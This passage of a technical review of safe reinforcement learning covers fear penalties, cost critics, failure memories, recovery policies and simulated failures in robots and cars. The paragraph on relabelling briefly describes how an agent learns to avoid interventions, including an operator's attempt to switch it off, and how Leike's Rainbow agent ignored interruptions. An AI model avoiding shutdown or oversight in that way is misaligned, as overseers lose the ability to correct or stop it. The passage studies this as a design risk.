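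Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. A collision ended the episode and incurred a cost of 1. Three standard algorithms, two of them designed to limit harm, learned quick but risky routes. Over 10 runs, the robot with the learned penalty collided far less often but earned less reward. The method handles only dangers that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad. They suggest scaling the penalty by severity, so that breaking a vase would be penalized less than hitting a baby.

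### Rare accidents make noisy estimates

The penalties above stay manageable because the reckless policies they deter fail often. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a car for which even a tiny chance of an accident is too high. Suppose an accident has probability p per trip and penalty r, and every other trip earns between −1 and 1. Accidents lower the average return by p × r. If that is much less than 1, the car can gain more by overtaking recklessly than it loses through accidents. Getting the accident rate down to p therefore requires r to be much larger than 1/p. For a target of one accident in a billion trips, the penalty must be well over a billion.

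The variance of the return, however, grows roughly as p × r². Suppose the probability of an accident, p, is 1 in 10,000 and the penalty, r, is 20,000. Accidents lower the average return by 2, but the standard deviation of a single trip's return is about 200. Estimating the average to within a standard error of 0.1 would take about 4 million trips, compared with 100 if there were no accidents. An agent that learns from 10,000 trips has a 37 percent chance of seeing no accident, in which case the reckless policy looks harmless. If it sees two, the policy looks twice as bad as it is.

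Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analysed algorithms that learn from the return of whole trips. Q-learning has a similar problem with individual updates. At a learning rate of 0.1, one accident with a penalty of 20,000 lowers an estimate by about 2,000, and the estimate takes around 70 accident-free updates to return to within 1 of its old value.

A danger model can reduce this noise by penalising near misses as well as accidents. If near misses are 100 times as common, a penalty 100 times smaller lowers the average return by the same amount with a hundredth of the variance. The danger model still needs accidents to learn from, and an agent has to make 1/p trips on average to produce one.

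Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that the most serious risks should be handled outside the learning process. In their design, the car learns to make decisions such as its target speed, its lane and which vehicles to let through. A planner that doesn't learn then finds a path that fits these decisions and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

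Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) recounts an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

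Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. If the final state has a potential of zero, the only term left is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The added rewards therefore can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment.

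The fear penalty, −λ × d(s′), doesn't have this form, because the agent doesn't get back what it lost when it leaves the danger zone. Suppose λ is 40, γ is 0.99, and the agent steps into a state with a danger score of 0.5, then into one with a score of zero. Intrinsic fear subtracts 20 from its return. A potential of −40 × d(s) would subtract 19.8 on the way in and add 20 on the way out, which is worth 19.8 after one step of discounting, so the two would cancel.

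This refund would also apply to disasters. An agent that fell from a state with a danger score of 1 would move from a potential of −40 to a final potential of zero, and so would receive 40 when it fell. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that starts with different Q-values. Fear in this form would make the agent cautious at first, but could not give it a lasting reason to avoid a disaster that its rewards fail to discourage.

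Whether that is an advantage depends on the original rewards. If they already penalize disaster enough, any change to the best policy makes the agent perform worse, although Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on this loss when good policies rarely enter danger states. If the designers forgot to include the harm in the rewards, they need the penalty to change the best policy.

### Fixed or adaptive fear

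An agent could be more fearful while it is still learning and less so later. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, studied this as a theory of how fear works in people and animals. They call the underlying conflict the safety-efficiency dilemma: a cautious learner gets hurt less but takes longer to find rewards. Their model combines ordinary Q-learning with a separate "Pavlovian" system, which learns how much pain to expect in each state and favours withdrawal. The system adds its estimate of expected pain, V_p(s), to the score of withdrawal actions only:

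score = (1 − ω) × Q(s, a) + ω × V_p(s)

For other actions, the second term is zero. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of fear. It can be fixed, or rise and fall with a running average of how far recent outcomes differed from the agent's predictions.

The model was tested on a grid where the goal was worth 1, painful squares carried a penalty of 0.1 and 10 percent of moves went astray. Of the three fixed weights tried, 0.5 led to the least pain over 1,000 episodes, but the agent needed more steps than with a weight of 0.1. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. Its strong aversion to approaching the goal made episodes longer, which gave it more chances to incur pain. The adaptive weight was almost as safe as a fixed weight of 0.5 and much more efficient. It settled at 0.42 instead of zero because the stray moves kept producing unexpected outcomes.

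The researchers tuned the adaptive rule for each environment, so they claim only that some setting eases the dilemma. They also had 28 people in virtual reality choose whether to touch or withdraw from jellyfish that could give them electric shocks. Simple measures of behaviour showed no significant effect, but a model with adaptive fear fitted people's choices and reaction times better than one with fixed fear.

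Lowering λ in the same way would be risky for an agent that uses a neural network, because the network can forget dangers. Mahajan and colleagues' simulated agents stored their values in tables, so they could not forget a danger when their fear faded. An agent that has learned to behave safely encounters few surprises, so this rule would reduce its penalty just as examples of failure disappear from its training data. An adaptive λ therefore needs a minimum value that still deters the agent. It could also respond to measured harm instead of surprise, rising whenever accidents or near misses exceed a set limit.

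### A procedure for setting λ

No experiment has tested a complete recipe for intrinsic fear, but these results suggest a reasonable way to proceed.

1. Write down the range of ordinary rewards, the discount factor and the longest time between disaster becoming unavoidable and happening. Use Thomas and colleagues' formula to calculate the lump sum, and increase it if reckless actions often go unpunished.
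2. Convert the lump sum into a fear factor. Intrinsic fear penalises the steps before a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself, so run the danger model on stored failures and add up its scores, counting 1 for the catastrophe. If the lump sum is 22 and the scores typically add up to 11, start with a λ of 2.
3. Check that this λ leaves the task worth doing. Run the danger model on episodes of good, safe behaviour, recorded from a person or a conventional controller, and multiply the total score by λ. If the result approaches the reward for the task, correct the labels or retrain the danger model before changing λ.
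4. Phase the penalty in, and train several agents at each of a few values, such as a third of the starting λ, the starting λ and three times that. Count catastrophes separately from reward. Choose the smallest λ beyond which catastrophes stop becoming rarer, provided that the agent still completes its task.
5. Repeat the second and third steps as training continues, because the danger model's scores can rise as failures become rarer.

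If the acceptable accident rate is so low that the required penalty far outweighs the ordinary rewards, the designers should block the dangerous actions directly instead of increasing λ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did this with their planner.

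## Using stored failures in cost estimates and in the choice of actions

The fear penalty changes an agent's behaviour only through training. Some methods instead use stored failures to increase a separate estimate of harm. Others check the stored failures, or models trained on them, each time the agent chooses an action, so they can override a policy that has forgotten a danger.

### Why estimates of harm come out too low

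In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward. A robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazard, with a limit of 25 per episode. The agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below the limit, so the designer sets an acceptable amount of harm instead of an exchange rate between harm and reward, such as λ. A cost critic, usually a neural network, estimates the future cost of taking a given action in a given state.

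Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that cost critics systematically underestimate harm. When an agent exceeds its cost limit, training moves it towards the actions with the lowest estimated cost. Because all the estimates contain errors, the lowest one is likely to be too low.

Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 12 only when both are 12, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 9. With ten actions, the lowest estimate averages barely more than 8. The errors on each action average zero, but choosing the minimum makes the result too low on average. The training target for the previous state includes this low value, so the error spreads to earlier states. Dangerous states then begin to look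 safe, and the agent enters them for the reward.

Gao and colleagues compared the critics' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes for constrained policy optimisation and for an algorithm that adjusts a penalty on cost during training. Both algorithms' estimates stayed well below the true costs in several environments.

### A memory that raises the estimate

Memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE) adds a cost to states that resemble past unsafe ones. It keeps a list of states in which the agent incurred a cost. The list is called a flashbulb memory, after the psychologists' term for a vivid memory of a shocking event. A fixed random matrix compresses each state into fewer numbers while roughly preserving the distances between states.

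For each new state, MICE finds the ten nearest states in memory. A stored state at distance l has a similarity of

ξ / (l² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001

The intrinsic cost, c_I, is the square root of the sum of the ten similarities. The table shows this calculation for a state close to several past failures, a state close to only one, and a state far from all of them.

| Ten nearest stored states | Similarity of each | Intrinsic cost |
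|---|---|---|
| All at distance 0.01 | 0.909 | 3.02 |
| One at 0.01, nine at 1 | 0.909 for one, 0.001 for the rest | 0.96 |
| All at distance 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

MICE then rescales these costs, so only their relative sizes matter. A state next to one past failure gets about a third of the cost of a state next to ten. This suits hazards the agent meets often, but it weakens the warning about a rare disaster, which may have only one example in memory.

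The cost critic's target is the actual cost, plus β × c_I, plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. MICE adjusts the weight β after each update, never letting it fall below zero:

new β = γ^n × (β − α × error / c_I)

Here n is the number of updates so far, α is the step size, and the error is the critic's estimate minus the true future cost. The true cost is unknown, so MICE approximates it with the costs along recent trajectories. Suppose β is 1, α is 0.1, c_I is 3, and the trajectories cost 16. If the critic estimates 10, the bracketed term is 1.2 and the memory's influence grows. If the critic estimates 22, the term is 0.8.

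The factor γ^n shrinks β regardless of the error. With γ at 0.99 and accurate estimates, the formula as printed reduces β to about 1 percent of its starting value within 30 updates. After 500 updates, the formula also multiplies any new correction by less than 0.01. Gao and colleagues need this decay to prove that the critic converges to the true costs, because it could not converge to them if the memory kept adding to its estimates. MICE therefore corrects estimates during learning and does not create a lasting aversion.

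### The bound and the benchmark results

MICE also limits how far each update can change the policy. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an update is at most

d − I + √(2φ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where d is the cost limit, φ is the largest permitted change in the policy, and I is the expected discounted total of the weighted intrinsic costs. The term ε_C measures how much the new policy's actions can change the expected cost in any one state. Constrained policy optimisation has the same bound without the −I, so the memory makes the bound tighter.

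The bound is still loose. With their settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400 × ε_C. Even if ε_C is only 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140, and the limit was 25 in most of their experiments. As β shrinks, so does I, until the bound is no better than the older one.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Gao and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated tasks for 10 million steps, with six random seeds. In four, a small robot had to reach goals among hazards or circle an area without leaving it. In the other four, a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Agents with MICE broke the limits much less than agents trained with most other methods, and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks, they stayed within the limit throughout training, and two methods designed for zero violations were as safe but earned less.

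Raising every cost estimate worked less well. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, performance fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. They also trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, which reduced the underestimation, but MICE estimated costs more accurately and had fewer violations.

### Whether a short memory brings forgetting back

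MICE's memory holds only the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited. Gao and colleagues chose this so that the memory would match the states the current policy is likely to reach. A smaller memory also takes less time to search.

They suggest that the memory also helps against catastrophic forgetting, but their experiments don't measure this, and the design makes it doubtful. Once a policy stops entering a hazard, the next memory contains no record of it, so the extra cost disappears around that hazard. The cost critic could then forget it, much as the DQN did in Adventure Seeker.

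A limit of 25 can hide this problem because the agent can keep visiting hazards and refilling its memory. A limit of zero would be a harder test, since an agent that met it would end up with an empty memory. Gao and colleagues report that MICE complied with a limit of zero in one navigation task. This is some evidence against rapid forgetting, though it is limited to that task and a run of fixed length.

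For tasks such as driving, where collecting unsafe states is too expensive, they suggest filling the memory from existing records. A designer could keep those records permanently alongside the recent states. β would also have to stop decaying at some minimum, or the records would soon have no effect.

### Looking up failures before acting

Failure Episodic Memory Alert, or FEMA, consults past failures while the agent is choosing an action. Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, designed it for robots that fall so often early in training that they collect little useful experience. It works as follows:

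1. When an episode ends in a fall or collision, FEMA stores the last K steps, along with the discounted reward the robot collected from each step until the end.
2. A network learns to represent states and actions so that similar dangers lie close together. It also learns to predict risk, which is higher when the remaining reward is lower. The steps just before a fall usually have the highest risk, because little reward is left to collect.
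3. At each new step, the policy proposes several actions, usually 5 or 10.
4. FEMA finds stored states within a set distance of the current one and keeps those with the worst outcomes.
5. It scores each proposed action and carries out the one with the highest score.

The score of action i is

S_i = D_i − λ_risk × ρ_i

where D_i is its distance from the stored failures and ρ_i is its predicted risk. Suppose a stumbling robot can lean forward, with a distance of 0.2 and a risk of 1.5, or take a step, with a distance of 0.9 and a risk of 0.3. If λ_risk is 0.5, leaning scores −0.55 and stepping scores 0.75, so the robot steps.

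Miao added FEMA to three learning algorithms and trained four simulated robots with each. Sample efficiency, which reflects how much experience an algorithm needs to reach a given level of reward, improved by 33 percent on average. The gains ranged from 2 percent for a humanoid trained with PPO to 62 percent for a two-legged walker trained with SAC. When the humanoid was trained with CrossQ, a more recent algorithm, its episodes between training steps 200,000 and 300,000 lasted an average of 829 steps with FEMA and 431 without it, out of a maximum of 1,000.

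FEMA also helped train a two-legged robot to climb stairs with 10-centimetre steps. The robot learned in simulation and then climbed a real staircase in about 7 seconds. An agent trained without FEMA performed too poorly in a second simulator for Miao to try it on the robot, so there is no direct comparison on real stairs.

FEMA's distance threshold for retrieving failures had a large effect. On a one-legged hopping robot, a threshold of 0.03 worked well. At 0.01, FEMA found too few matches and early learning slowed down. At 0.50, it retrieved failures that were barely relevant to the current state, and the robot became overcautious and earned much less reward. Using only the matches with the worst outcomes also helped prevent overcaution.

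These experiments measure how quickly robots learn and how long they stay upright, and the robots fall often enough to fill the memory. But FEMA typically updates its memory only after 100 to 300 new failures, and in the stair-climbing task only after 2,500. A robot whose only failures were 20 serious accidents would never trigger an update. A designer concerned about rare accidents would have to add each one to the memory immediately.

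### Storing the actions that led back to safety

A record of a fall can help an agent rule out an action, but it doesn't show what to do instead. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) therefore proposes storing successful recoveries. The designers first define a danger measure between 0 and 1, based for example on the distance to an obstacle. Whenever an action lowers the measure from 0.5 or above to below 0.5, the agent stores that action, its reward and the features of the state in a separate buffer. The buffer keeps these recoveries even though the learning algorithm discards its ordinary data after each round.

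A clustering algorithm groups the stored recoveries by similarity. When the agent is in danger, the method looks up the group that best matches the current state. If the policy's proposed action is in that group, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the agent takes whichever action in the group earned the highest reward.

Hsu and colleagues compared their method with intrinsic fear. The table shows total failures during training, scaled so that the worst of the nine algorithms in each task scores 1. The first column of results is for PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost, and the second is for the same algorithm with the recovery buffer added.

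| Task | PPO with cost penalty | With recovery buffer | Intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among fixed hazards | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Push a box among fixed hazards | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Survive among moving hazards | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Push a block without toppling it | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Turn a pen without dropping it | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Turn an egg without crushing it | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

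Adding the buffer reduced failures in every task except the pen task. Intrinsic fear had the fewest failures of all nine algorithms in the two tasks with fixed hazards, but it earned the lowest reward in the first of them. Hsu and colleagues attribute the low reward to the fear radius, which treats every state shortly before a failure as if it always led to failure. Intrinsic fear did much worse with moving hazards, perhaps because a position that is safe at one moment can become fatal.

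The comparison does not isolate the effect of the memory. Intrinsic fear ran on a DQN or a related algorithm, while the buffer ran on PPO. The buffer method's designers also supplied its danger measure, whereas intrinsic fear had to learn one from failures.

The buffer's main weakness is that it stores only single actions. If a car brakes for ten steps to get out of danger, the buffer keeps only the last one. This matters because, in an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a method that checked only the next step prevented catastrophes when a puck could stop at once, but not when it needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed. Hsu and colleagues suggest storing short sequences of actions instead.

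### Handing control to a recovery policy

A recovery policy can act for as many steps as it takes to get out of danger. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one policy to maximise reward and a second to reduce risk. A safety critic, a cost critic that estimates the discounted probability of a catastrophe, decides which policy is in control:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × [average of Q_risk(s′, a′)]

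Here c is 1 if state s is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

Together, the discount γ_risk and the threshold set how long before a catastrophe the agent reacts, much as the fear radius does. Suppose γ_risk is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. If a catastrophe is certain, the recovery policy takes control five steps before it, because 0.8^5 is about 0.33, just above the threshold. If the chance is one half, it takes control two steps before. The critic also receives the action as an input, so it could learn that one control in a chemical plant is dangerous in every state. A danger model that receives only states cannot learn this.

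Before training, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected examples of catastrophes, for instance by steering a simulated agent into the nearest obstacle. They stored these examples in a separate buffer, which they used to train the critic and the recovery policy. The task policy had its own buffer, which recorded the action it had proposed even when the recovery policy had acted instead. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task, because the task policy never learned what happened when it proposed an unsafe action.

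Relabelling has a drawback when the intervention comes from a person. Leike and colleagues' Rainbow agent ignored interruptions because it learned from the actions actually carried out. A relabelled agent learns which of its own proposals lead to an intervention, so it has a reason to avoid interventions that reduce its reward. This avoidance is useful when a recovery policy is steering the agent away from a wall, but much less useful when an operator is trying to switch it off.

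Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of completed tasks to catastrophes. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and about 3 times as high on a physical surgical robot that had to move around obstacles. One rival method used the same critic, trained on the same examples, but subtracted the critic's estimate, times a constant, from the reward, much as intrinsic fear does. The results are therefore good evidence that this critic prevents more catastrophes when it can change the agent's actions than when it only supplies a penalty. The penalty methods were also more sensitive to the size of the constant.

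The researchers removed parts of the method in turn on one of these tasks, which was to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. Performance was much worse without the initial training on examples of catastrophes. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after that training made much less difference. The agent also did well with only 1,000 stored transitions instead of 20,000. In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when catastrophes happened, so the agent had usually detected the danger but failed to escape it.

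### Frozen protection and its price

While the task policy keeps learning, *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) freezes both the failure predictor and the recovery policy, because a robot that avoids failures produces too few new examples to train the recovery policy well. The predictor looks only a few steps ahead. Replacing this predictor with Recovery RL's critic increased the number of episodes with failures in four simulated tasks, from 879 to 1,687 in the worst case.

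On a real robot arm that had to push objects and kick a ball, the method reduced failures by 73 percent compared with ordinary training. People first had to steer the arm through 40 to 80 examples each of completing the task, failing at it and recovering from near-failure, which took 30 to 60 minutes per task. *SEVI* (2026) also trains a recovery policy before the task begins, using 200 recoveries that people performed by remote control on a real robot. This policy learns only how to get back to safety.

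A fixed recovery policy can still perform poorly. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) gave simulated walking robots a fixed recovery controller that took over whenever the robot left a safe region set by the designers. Compared with ordinary PPO, falls during training were 255 times rarer on a two-legged runner, 43 times rarer on a four-legged "ant" and 21 times rarer on a model of a commercial robot dog. These figures apply only when the controller already exists. On the ant, 8.7 percent of the controller's interventions ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on the runner.

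Daneshmand and colleagues point out that the learning policy learns little about handling unsafe states if the controller always handles them. They therefore trained the policy to imitate the controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries. This greatly increased the ant's reward.

### If the policy forgets

The table compares what protects an agent whose ordinary policy has forgotten a danger.

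| Method | When it acts | What the agent then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | During training | Enough updates to correct the policy before it reaches the danger |
| MICE | During training | The same, plus a memory that still includes the danger |
| FEMA | At every step | The policy still proposing at least one safe action |
| Recovery buffer | When measured danger is high | A stored action that works in one step |
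| Recovery RL | When predicted risk is high | A critic and recovery policy that have not forgotten either |
| Failure-Aware RL | When predicted failure is likely | A frozen predictor that recognises the situation |

FEMA's protection is limited because it chooses only among actions the policy itself proposes. If a forgetful policy gives safe actions a probability of 5 percent, ten proposals include at least one safe action 40 percent of the time. If the probability drops to 1 percent, that happens only about 10 percent of the time. When none of the proposals is safe, FEMA can only choose among dangerous actions.

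Recovery RL doesn't need the task policy to supply a safe action, but its critic keeps training and could forget as new transitions dilute the original examples. Reserving part of each batch for catastrophes or freezing the critic would help, but a frozen critic can't learn about new dangers, and its estimates can become inaccurate as the task policy changes.

Early training provides indirect evidence that this kind of protection can still work after a task policy forgets about danger, because a new policy hasn't learned to avoid danger either. The low failure counts for Recovery RL and SafeExplorer include this period. But a skilled policy that forgets one danger may approach it faster, or from a different direction, than any new policy did. A stronger test would replace a trained task policy with a deliberately reckless one, leave the protection in place and count the catastrophes.

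A safeguard that prevents accidents can also hide an agent's forgetting. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong test, counting only accidents would have missed the attempts that the classifier blocked. Designers who use a recovery policy should therefore record every intervention and investigate if the rate rises. They can also keep a fear penalty in the learning target, so that the task policy learns to avoid danger itself and the recovery policy intervenes less often.

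## Teaching danger the agent has not experienced

Most of the methods described so far rely on failures the agent has already had. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, the agent can't fill its own danger buffer, so the examples have to come from another source, such as recordings of others, a model's predictions, a simulator, a human overseer, or measurements of the human body.

### Recordings of someone else's mistake

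People often learn to fear something by seeing how others react to it. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, built an agent that learns about a fatal mistake from a few short recordings:

1. The researchers record a series of three actions that leads from a safe position towards the danger. Other recordings show three actions in any other direction. There are 38 examples of each kind.
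2. A neural network turns each sequence of three images into a list of numbers and writes it to a memory.
3. While the agent acts, the same network encodes the agent's own last three images and measures how similar they are to the stored sequences.
4. A classifier uses the match to estimate the probability that the agent is repeating the fatal behaviour. If this probability is above a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward proportional to it.

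If the maximum penalty is 1 and the probability is 0.7, the agent receives a penalty of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.60 and no penalty with a threshold of 0.95.

The test used Miniworld Sidewalk, a simulated street seen in first person, where agents trained with PPO had to walk along the pavement to a goal within 150 steps. Stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty, so the rewards contain no direct warning. In a follow-up, *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 26 recordings. The table shows the average number of steps per episode over five runs.

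| Agent | 2025, all 1,000 episodes | 2026, last 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 115 | 117 |
| Memory of single images | 61 | 44 |
| Memory of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 126 |
| Memory of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 142 |
| Memory of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 134 |

The agent with single images came from the group's earlier work and had no threshold. It received a small penalty at every step, so it earned the most reward by ending the episode quickly, much like an agent with an untrained danger model.

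At a threshold of 0.60, the agents clearly survived longer than plain PPO. In the follow-up, the improvement at 0.25 was not statistically significant. Results at 0.95 were unstable. When the agents learned from the memory's penalty alone, one or two of the five runs failed badly and average survival fell to 100 steps. None of these agents learned the task itself. Their average reward stayed near zero, compared with 0.77 for an agent guided by a known good policy.

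Sanchez and colleagues liken the effect of a low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder. On one theory, people with this disorder store irrelevant features of a threat and so feel at risk in harmless situations. A low threshold similarly penalises anything that even slightly resembles the recordings, so the agent should survive for a long time but explore little. At a high threshold, the agent should take more risks.

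The results only partly fit the anxiety explanation. In the first study, agents with a threshold of 0.95 did have shorter episodes, but those at 0.60 had longer episodes than the supposedly more anxious agents at 0.25. The agents at 0.25 also found the goal more often than those at 0.60. The follow-up attributes the weak result at 0.25 to a penalty that applies too rarely, which is the opposite of the anxiety explanation. The follow-up's account is hard to accept, because lowering a given classifier's threshold can only make the penalty apply more often.

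The method also assumes an agent can do its task without resembling the recordings. In a racing game where touching the grass ended the episode, Sanchez and colleagues showed agents 26 examples of leaving the road. These agents lasted 18 to 25 steps, compared with 33 for plain PPO, probably because the edge of the road is also in view during good driving. Agents shown examples of driving in the middle of the road lasted 81 to 88 steps, though they earned less of the game's own reward.

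Fears in the memory are permanent, even if the agent's experience contradicts them. The 2025 paper advises against using the method in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could lead to unexpected risks. To make the recordings, someone also has to approach the danger with a camera whose view roughly matches what the agent will see.

### Predicting harm with a learned model

A world model is a network that predicts what will follow from an action. An agent with a good one could recognise a dangerous action without having tried it. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (August 2026) uses this idea in a method called SAGE, short for self-aware guided exploration. Several networks predict the next state and the probability of a safety violation, and SAGE combines their outputs into a fear signal:

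F = β × ĉ + (1 − β) × σ̂

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of a violation, σ̂ is the model's uncertainty on a comparable scale, and β sets their relative weight. SAGE can also calculate fear over several imagined steps.

A second signal, curiosity, measures how far the last prediction was from what actually happened. SAGE rescales it to a value ρ, which we can take to run from 0 in familiar situations to 1 in very unfamiliar ones, and uses it to set the agent's tolerance for fear:

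τ = τ_max − ρ × (τ_max − τ_min)

When F exceeds τ, an expert briefly takes control. The expert can be a person, a conventional controller or another trained policy.

If β is 0.6, the predicted probability of a violation is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.3, fear is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the tolerance ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, it is 0.47 on a familiar road with ρ at 0.1, and the agent keeps control. On an unfamiliar road with ρ at 0.9, the tolerance is 0.23, so the same level of fear exceeds it and the expert takes over.

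One weakness is that σ̂, the measure of uncertainty, ignores disagreement between the networks. Each network predicts an average outcome and a spread around it, and σ̂ is the average of those spreads. If five networks predict five different positions for a pedestrian, each with little spread, σ̂ is small. Curiosity can reveal the error, but only after the agent has taken the step.

SAGE trains the agent to imitate the expert's actions. It weights each one by exp(d), where d is the critic's estimated value of the expert's action minus its estimate for the agent's own action. If the critic wrongly values a dangerous action by the agent 2 points above the expert's, d is −2 and the expert's correction has a weight of only 0.14. The critic's mistakes can therefore weaken the corrections that matter most.

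SAGE also penalises violations, using Thomas and colleagues' formula with an extra term for fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and disaster happens 20 steps after it becomes unavoidable, the violation penalty is about 22 + 1.2λ. The derivation counts the fear penalty once per trajectory, but the learning target subtracts it at every step. Counting it at every step gives a violation penalty of about 22 + 121λ, so the published one may be too small to guarantee that safe behaviour has the higher value.

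The researchers took 100 test scenarios from Waymo's driving records and made the other vehicles drive more dangerously. SAGE collided in 13 percent of them, compared with 29 percent for an earlier fear-based method and 44 percent for SAC. In the unaltered scenarios, the rates were 9, 12 and 21 percent. On a small ground robot, SAGE completed all 80 indoor trials, 20 in each of four obstacle courses. HG-DAgger, which also learns from expert corrections, completed 70, and a conventional planner completed 58.

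SAC had no expert, so the driving comparison measures the effect of the expert's help as well as that of the fear signal. SAGE's expert in the Waymo experiment was a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which presumably had collisions in simulation. On the robot, the training signal for harm began to rise when an obstacle came within 1 metre and reached its maximum at 0.5 metres. The model could therefore learn about danger from near misses, but this works only if some measurable quantity reliably gets worse before a catastrophe.

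The researchers acknowledge that fear can be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a situation is very unusual, and they do not claim that SAGE guarantees safety.

### Failures made in a simulator

Predictions of failure are particularly doubtful when a model has seen few failures, and robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot actions, for example by releasing an object too early, and ran them in a simulator to see which ones failed. On average across four sets of tasks, a publicly released world model rated half of the failures as successes. It separated failures from successes no better than chance.

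After further training that included these failures, the model rated only 29 percent of failures as successes, but it also rated 58 percent of successes as failures. It separated the two slightly better than chance. Most of the actual failures were botched tasks, not accidents, but a fear signal based on such a model would miss many dangers and raise many false alarms.

A simulator can produce many failures without harming anyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more cautiously in the real world. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) developed this into a two-phase procedure. The agent first trains in several sandbox environments where catastrophes don't matter, then adapts to a new environment where they do.

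*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. The researchers shifted, rotated or mistimed successful grasps to create 62,000 simulated attempts, about 13,600 of which included failures. Before training on this data, the best of five world models predicted object movement only 10 percent more accurately than a baseline that assumed nothing moved. Training with the data and two extra learning signals reduced one model's error by 28 percent overall, with a reduction of 37 percent on clips without failures but only 21 percent on clips with them. On videos of real failures, the predicted images improved only slightly, by 0.68 decibels, or roughly 14 percent less squared error per pixel.

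Researchers can also use recorded failures to generate new ones. *FailureGen* (2026) takes the movements from a real failure, places them in a scene where the robot had succeeded, and generates a video of the result. A detector trained on real and generated videos found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for one trained on real videos alone. This approach still needs some real failures, but *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that a world model adapted using only successful demonstrations could generate realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. A realistic video doesn't prove that the same action would fail in reality, so Xu, Hu and colleagues carried out the altered actions.

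A simulator can also leave out the danger that matters. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that differences between the simulator and the world can lead to serious errors. For example, an agent can't learn to make way for ambulances in a driving simulator that has none. Saunders and colleagues point out that people are especially hard to simulate, although safety matters most in tasks that involve them.

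Simulated failures create another problem for intrinsic fear. If the danger buffer contains only simulated states and the safe buffer contains only states from a real camera, the danger model can separate them by their graphics. It would then give every real state a low danger score, including real dangers. The designer should also put simulated safe states in the safe buffer and test the model on real near misses.

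### What human labels cost

When a human overseer blocks a dangerous action, the result is a labelled example without a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues, whose Pong experiment relied on such labels, also worked out how much labour they take:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about four hours.

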